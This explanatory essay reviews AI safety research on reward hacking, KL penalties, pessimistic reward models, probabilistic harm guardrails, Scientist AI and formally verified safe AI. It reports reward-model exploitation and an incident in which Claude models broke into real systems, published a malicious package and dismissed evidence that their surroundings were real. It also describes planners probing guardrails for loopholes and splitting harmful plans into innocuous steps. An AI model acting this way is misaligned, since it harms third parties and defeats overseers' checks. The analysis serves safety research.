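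Kwa and colleagues examined two language reward models and found that the models' scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. Using the best result 1 per cent of the time would have meant diverging from the original language model by 13.35 nats to gain only about 0.026 points. This is reassuring for reward models of that kind, although Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality. Profit is a more worrying reward, because one badly mispriced contract could outweigh thousands of ordinary decisions.

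KL penalties have a mixed record in practice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a language model to score well with a judge model, with either no KL penalty or one of four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all the trained models exploited the first judge's errors to a similar degree. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) got better results than a KL penalty by steering training towards solutions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward.

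In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a more targeted KL penalty to preserve a chosen persona of a model while training the model towards a reward under a different prompt. *Reward hacking*, the exploitation of errors in the reward, fell from between 42 and 55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. What a KL penalty preserves may therefore matter as much as its strength.

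### A pessimistic reward model without a KL penalty

Developers could instead make the reward itself pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) start by using an ordinary reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. They then train the model to score that answer lower relative to an answer from a reference policy, while still fitting the human preferences in its training data. Repeating this many times reduces high scores that the data do not support, without measuring disagreement in an ensemble.

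They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with about a billion parameters. A larger language model compared the summaries with ones written by people. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's summary, with the divergence from the reference policy in brackets:

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
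| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, but training against the pessimistic one did not. The correction was made by searching for the best of 64 answers, which can raise an answer's probability at most 64-fold and so limits the divergence to 4.2 nats. It still worked when the final policy was 114 nats from the reference. A large divergence therefore does not always indicate bad behaviour, and adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward made the results worse.

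However, the pessimistic method scored only 0.6 points higher than the usual method, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, which reached 40.2 per cent. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic method scored 98.3 per cent and the usual one 91.8.

Xu and colleagues also prove that their method does about as well as any best-of-n policy the data cover, if the class of possible reward models includes the true one. The proof does not help with plans the data don't cover, or with consistent mistakes by the human raters. The tests used short texts and small models, so they show that pessimism can replace a KL penalty on such tasks, but not that it would restrain a superhuman planner.

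### Whether cautious early training backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution early in training can make later reward hacking worse. They first trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on human preferences, each with a different strength of implicit KL penalty. They then trained each version to score well with an ensemble of three smaller reward models, and used its accuracy on school maths problems as the true measure of quality.

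Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by adding up the periods when growth in the learned reward exceeds growth in true accuracy. The result was 31.1 for the least cautious version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most cautious. They suggest that cautious training makes the model's answers less varied, so later training concentrates on answers that the reward models judge inaccurately.

The evidence for this is weak. The paper reports no repeat runs, and three unrelated numbers have a one in six chance of being in increasing order. The strength of the KL penalty in the second stage also depended on the setting used in the first, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of early training.

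The measure is also hard to interpret. It divides each reward by its starting value, and for the least cautious version the resulting gap fell as low as minus three million, which suggests that a starting value was close to zero. The gap was mostly negative in all three versions, but the measure counts only the positive parts.

The proposed explanation has problems too. The three versions gave almost equally varied answers after the first stage, and the most cautious version's answers became slightly more varied during the second. Sahoo and colleagues state that a stronger penalty makes answers less varied, but they derive the opposite in their proof. They acknowledge that they need to test more settings, models and tasks. Their result is a reason to test whether cautious early training helps, but it is weak evidence that caution generally backfires.

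### Discounting evidence of real harm

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, although separate copies shown the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a later simulated version of the task, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per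 cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. These results suggest that pursuing a task can bias an agent's judgement of what is uncertain, and that recognising a risk may not be enough to stop it. Anthropic did not test an uncertainty penalty, so the incidents don't show whether one would have helped. However, a penalty based on the model's own stated doubts would have been too small while the model was treating real systems as simulated.

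## Safety proposals that rely on a separate model of the world

In Anthropic's tests, copies of Claude without the task's earlier context judged the evidence better than the copy pursuing the task. This is a reason to have a separate system judge risk. A *guardrail* estimates the harm a proposed action would do and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

A large enough predicted gain can outweigh an uncertainty penalty, but it can't override a guardrail that limits the chance of harm, even if both use the same world model. With λ at 2, a plan with a predicted gain of 1,000 and an uncertainty of 50 scores 900 and beats a familiar plan that gains 10. If the same plan has a 5 per cent chance of serious harm, a guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent blocks it. This difference matters for open-ended goals because their predicted gains have no upper limit. The designers can also make the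 limit stricter for worse harms without changing the planner's goal.

### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out how a guardrail could limit harm without knowing which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. The committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the estimate from the member who is right. Real theories are not equally credible, so the guardrail weights each by its probability, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does, and ignores those with too little weight.

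Suppose a guardrail has four theories about what would happen if the café chain sold its customers' purchase histories:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight as a share of this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1% | 100% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.2% | 26% |
| C | 0.04 | 30% | 4% |
| D | 0.01 | 90% | 1% |

The guardrail keeps every theory whose share in the last column is at least α and uses the highest chance of harm among them. With α at 0.03, it keeps A, B and C, and its estimate is 30 per cent. With α at 0.005, it keeps all four, and its estimate is 90 per cent. The weighted average is 2.2 per cent, so a guardrail that used the average with a 5 per cent limit would allow the sale.

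Let w be the true theory's starting weight, and δ the chance of failure that the designers accept. If α is less than δ · w, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

at every step and for every action. The proof starts with the same gambling argument as Cohen and Hutter's theorem:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ · w, so it always stays above α.
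2. All the weights together add up to 1, so a theory's share in the last column is never smaller than its weight. The guardrail therefore always keeps the true theory.
3. The highest estimate in a set that includes the true theory can't be lower than the true theory's own estimate.

As with Yu and colleagues' guarantee, a planner can't find an exception by searching harder. The guardrail can also be much less pessimistic than Cohen and Hutter's agent. If w is 0.5 and δ is 1 per cent, any α below 0.005 is small enough, because the guardrail only has to keep the true theory, not the improbable theories that closely resemble it. It can therefore ignore a theory in which the first new sandwich leads to disaster.

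However, w could again be far smaller. If it is one in a million, α has to be below one in 100 million, and the guardrail has to account for many more theories that predict disaster. If the true theory isn't in the class, there is no guarantee. Bengio and colleagues also note that a full theory of the world would usually be too large to compute with, and list bounds for partial theories as an open problem.

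A second proven result applies to data that are independent samples from a fixed source. In this case, the guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of weight and chance of harm, which is C in the table. Once the true theory has the largest weight, any theory with a higher product must predict at least as high a chance of harm as the true one. But the result doesn't establish how much data this takes, and a planner's data aren't independent, because its actions affect what it observes next.

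Cohen and Hutter's argument about typed-in rewards also applies to the records of harm. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both a theory that defines harm by what really happens and one that defines it by what the records show. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to do so.

### A test with an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten features, which the agent can observe. Only some features add to the reward, and the agent isn't told which, so there are 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. An arm's average reward is the number of these rewarded features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode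 ends, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. Episodes last at most 25 pulls, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore shows no clear advantage for the cautious rule over averaging.

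The paper doesn't report how many safe actions the guardrail blocked, but the settings allow an estimate. The explosion threshold is a reward of about 4.1. An arm with two features that add reward has less than a 2 per cent chance of exceeding it, and an arm with three has about a 13 per cent chance. If the guardrail permits a risk of up to 10 per cent per pull, about half of all arms are within that limit.

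At the start, though, a guardrail with α below about 0.001 keeps all 1,024 theories, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward, so it allows only arms with at most two features, about one in twenty. In roughly 57 per cent of episodes, none of the ten arms qualifies, so the episode ends before the first pull and the agent never gets the data that would show which arms are safe. A larger α would avoid this, but the guarantee rules nothing out for any α above about 0.001.

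Less cautious settings, where α was large, also failed where accuracy mattered most. The guardrail usually underestimated the risk from arms with a 50 per cent chance of exploding. Across all arms, it overestimated the risk more often than the theory required, but this was because of its results on the less dangerous ones.

Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit on risk was 10 per cent per pull. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk 25 times has a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion. To keep the total risk to 1 per cent over a million actions, the limit would have to be about one in 100 million per action. A guardrail for a long-running agent therefore has to estimate very small probabilities reliably.

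### Training a predictor without goals

Calculating exact weights for realistic theories would take far too much computing power, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with a neural network. If training gave that network goals of its own, it might understate the risk of plans that served those goals.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose the *Scientist AI* to avoid this. It would generate theories that explain its data and answer questions with probabilities, but it would not pursue goals. People could use it for research or to check the actions that an agent proposes. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts the design with current assistants, whose training to please people teaches them to "care" about the consequences of their answers. (LawZero is a non-profit organisation that works on the design.)

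*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that the predictor at the centre of this design is unlikely to acquire hidden goals. The predictor's training data separate facts from claims. For example, a record might state that a supplier wrote "the milk is fresh", leaving the predictor to estimate whether the milk was fresh. The predictor therefore learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training also uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it.

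This second rule is necessary because a predictor can steer events while being perfectly accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and if the predictor gives a rise any probability between 25 and 75 per cent, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could push the number towards 10, while making only correct forecasts, by giving a rise a 75 per cent chance whenever the number was below 10 and a 25 per cent chance whenever it was above.

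Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to treat two futures alike if they differ only in ways that were equally likely beforehand. A predictor with the same symmetry can't favour 10 over −10. They point out that such a predictor could still pull the number towards zero, because changing the sign of zero leaves it the same. The requirement applies to the training process, so an imperfectly trained predictor can still break the symmetry by accident.

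The main theorem addresses such accidents. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind a guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The proof groups all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the most by which training multiplies that share. Then

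probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

After training, the dangerous share of every group is at most C · R, so the same limit holds for all the groups together. This is reassuring only if C · R is small, and nobody can compute C or R in practice.

To show why R might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users through 100 bad replies each would require the guardrail to misjudge 10,000 replies in the same direction. If the misjudgements were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence.

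The illustration is too optimistic, because errors in a trained model often have a common cause. A single false generalisation, such as that lonely people always benefit from more time with a chatbot, could produce all 10,000 misjudgements. If one predictor in 100 had learned it, R would be about 1 per cent. According to an appendix to the paper, dangerous predictors may not be rare if the dangerous errors barely affect the training score.

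The argument for a small C is that nothing in the training objective rewards predictors for being dangerous. This removes an obvious reason for training to favour them, but it doesn't give a value for C. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. This search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim even if it found none.

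They also respond to the objection that a network may encode information that its outputs leave out. Their predictor can explain its estimates through statements in ordinary language, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, since a network could encode information that it can't express in words.

### Honest answers about unfamiliar plans

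A predictor without hidden goals can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on its data, its starting assumptions and its model class, and not on what the answers will bring about. They exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. Their theorem also judges danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the same data, not by what would actually happen. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, the ideal reasoner may miss it too.

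In practice, an honest predictor with broad knowledge would help a great deal. The café chain's models had no variable for regulators, but a predictor trained on laws and news reports would have learned that companies have paid fines for selling personal data, so it could flag a danger the chain's designers had never considered. The 400 linked contracts are harder to assess. Even a predictor trained on every relevant law may have no evidence about how so many unusual contracts would interact. Its honest estimate of the chance of failure might then be 3 per cent when the plan is almost certain to fail.

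If the starting weights were right and the calculation exact, such answers would still be reliable on average, even for plans that a planner chose for their low estimates, but this isn't guaranteed for an approximation. The 2026 paper's accuracy argument assumes that, with enough training, the predictor's answers become close to the exact ones on nearly all the questions it meets in use. Serious overconfidence, such as answering "under 5 per cent" when the exact answer is above 10 per cent, would then be rare. Bengio and colleagues compare the remaining cases to established scientific theories that failed when experiments first tested them under new conditions.

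A planner that searches for plans the guardrail will allow makes those rare cases more common among the questions the guardrail receives. The paper's scope excludes deliberately misleading questions and the safety of agents built around the predictor. Its theorem is therefore evidence that the guardrail wouldn't deceive its users, but not that it could withstand a superhuman planner.

### Proofs about a model of the world

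A more ambitious approach is to demand a proof before the agent acts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- **A world model** describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

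The planner can remain a black box, because the guarantee comes from checking its outputs. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. People could therefore rely on a small checking program without understanding the plan or the proof, which would be a great advantage with a superhuman planner.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank above those. Different parts of a system can use different levels. Engineers might model a sensor very rigorously but have to accept a weaker model of its users.

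The paper suggests modelling people with a set of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction, and requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in the set. This is another worst-case rule, so the designers would again have to decide how much pessimism to accept.

The approach works best when the model only has to cover a small, well-defined part of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples such as translating a program into another language while proving that it still does the same thing, and a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Even in these cases, the real world can differ from the model. They mention that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

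The best-known attempt to build such systems has since narrowed its aims. Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In an interview published by ARIA (2025), he recalled thinking that the programme would probably find no suitable team for the second phase of its machine-learning work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now focuses on mathematical tools and cybersecurity, in response to rapid advances in AI, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes a toolkit that would let large groups of AI agents produce formally verified work. This is a sensible use of the approach, since a program's behaviour is much easier to model than a company's, but producing more proofs faster doesn't make a model of customers or regulators more accurate.

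### Who bounds the world model's error

A proof about a model applies to the real world only as far as the model is right, and small errors add up over long horizons, as in Lobel and Parr's bound. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a ten-year plan with daily steps and an ε of 0.001, this lower bound is only 2.6 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent, ε would have to be about one in 360,000. The verifier can't estimate ε, because it only checks the plan against the model. The estimate has to come from experts, past data or tests, which are least reliable for unprecedented plans.

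The paper answers the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works only if the stated uncertainty covers the model's actual error, the same condition Yu and colleagues needed for their penalty.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This is a reasonable reply to fears of an AI system that deliberately seizes power, since such a plan would need accurate predictions to succeed. It doesn't apply to model exploitation, where wrong predictions cause the harm, as when a planner bankrupts the café chain because its model overrated a contract. Even a deliberate plan may require accurate predictions about only a few things, whereas a proof of safety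 has to cover every way the plan could do harm.

Proponents of a separate world model also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this is an advantage over a penalty based on an ensemble's disagreement. For example, a regulator reading an audited model could notice that it leaves out privacy law, but could not notice that it leaves out a possibility no one has thought of.

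### Defining harm

All these proposals need a definition of harm. If the café's guardrail counts only injuries and broken laws, it will allow a legal plan that drives a town's other cafés out of business. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a simple stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail once a system optimises against it. They therefore expect an AI system that plans well to need a highly accurate specification.

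A guardrail can also be uncertain about the definition of harm. In Bengio and colleagues' 2024 design, a written rule can mean different things under different theories, and the guardrail uses the most worrying credible interpretation. This protects against a loophole that only one interpretation permits. But if a credible interpretation of "harm" includes a competitor's lost sales, the guardrail will block almost every successful business plan.

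The 2026 paper acknowledges that a definition of harm able to withstand strong optimisation might solve the alignment problem by itself. Bengio and colleagues reply that their definition doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis and is not a goal for the predictor. This reply is convincing when the predictor is used alone. But when the predictor checks a planner's proposals, the planner is optimising under that definition, and its plans can include any harm the definition omits.

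### Plans chosen because the guardrail allows them

If the 2024 bound were calculated exactly, it would hold however hard the planner searched. A neural network that estimates the bound will underestimate the risk of some plans, and a planner can search for those plans. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

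Keeping the guardrail's estimates secret from the planner would make this harder, but the planner could still learn from refusals. Suppose the guardrail wrongly allows one harmful plan in 10,000. If the planner submits 10,000 unrelated harmful plans, there is a 63 per cent chance at least one gets through. With 100 attempts the chance is only 1 per cent, so a limit on resubmissions would help. The limit would also block some useful work, because an overcautious guardrail refuses many good plans and the planner may need several attempts to get one accepted.

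A harmful plan can also consist of steps that each look acceptable. The guardrail in the 2026 paper blocks an answer if giving it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. If 1,000 answers each raise the odds by 1 per cent and their effects multiply, together they raise the odds about 21,000-fold, for example from one in a million to about one in 50. The paper sets a separate limit for the system's use as a whole, but according to the paper, designers must check or assume that the individual decisions keep within it.

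Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that its world model is wrong, and switching to a trusted backup if any appear. They also suggest approving plans for a limited time, so that the proof has less to cover and the system needs fresh approval to continue. Both measures help if an error becomes visible before it does serious damage. The café chain would notice falling sales within days, but it might not learn of a mistake about privacy law until the regulator wrote to it, long after the purchase histories had been sold.
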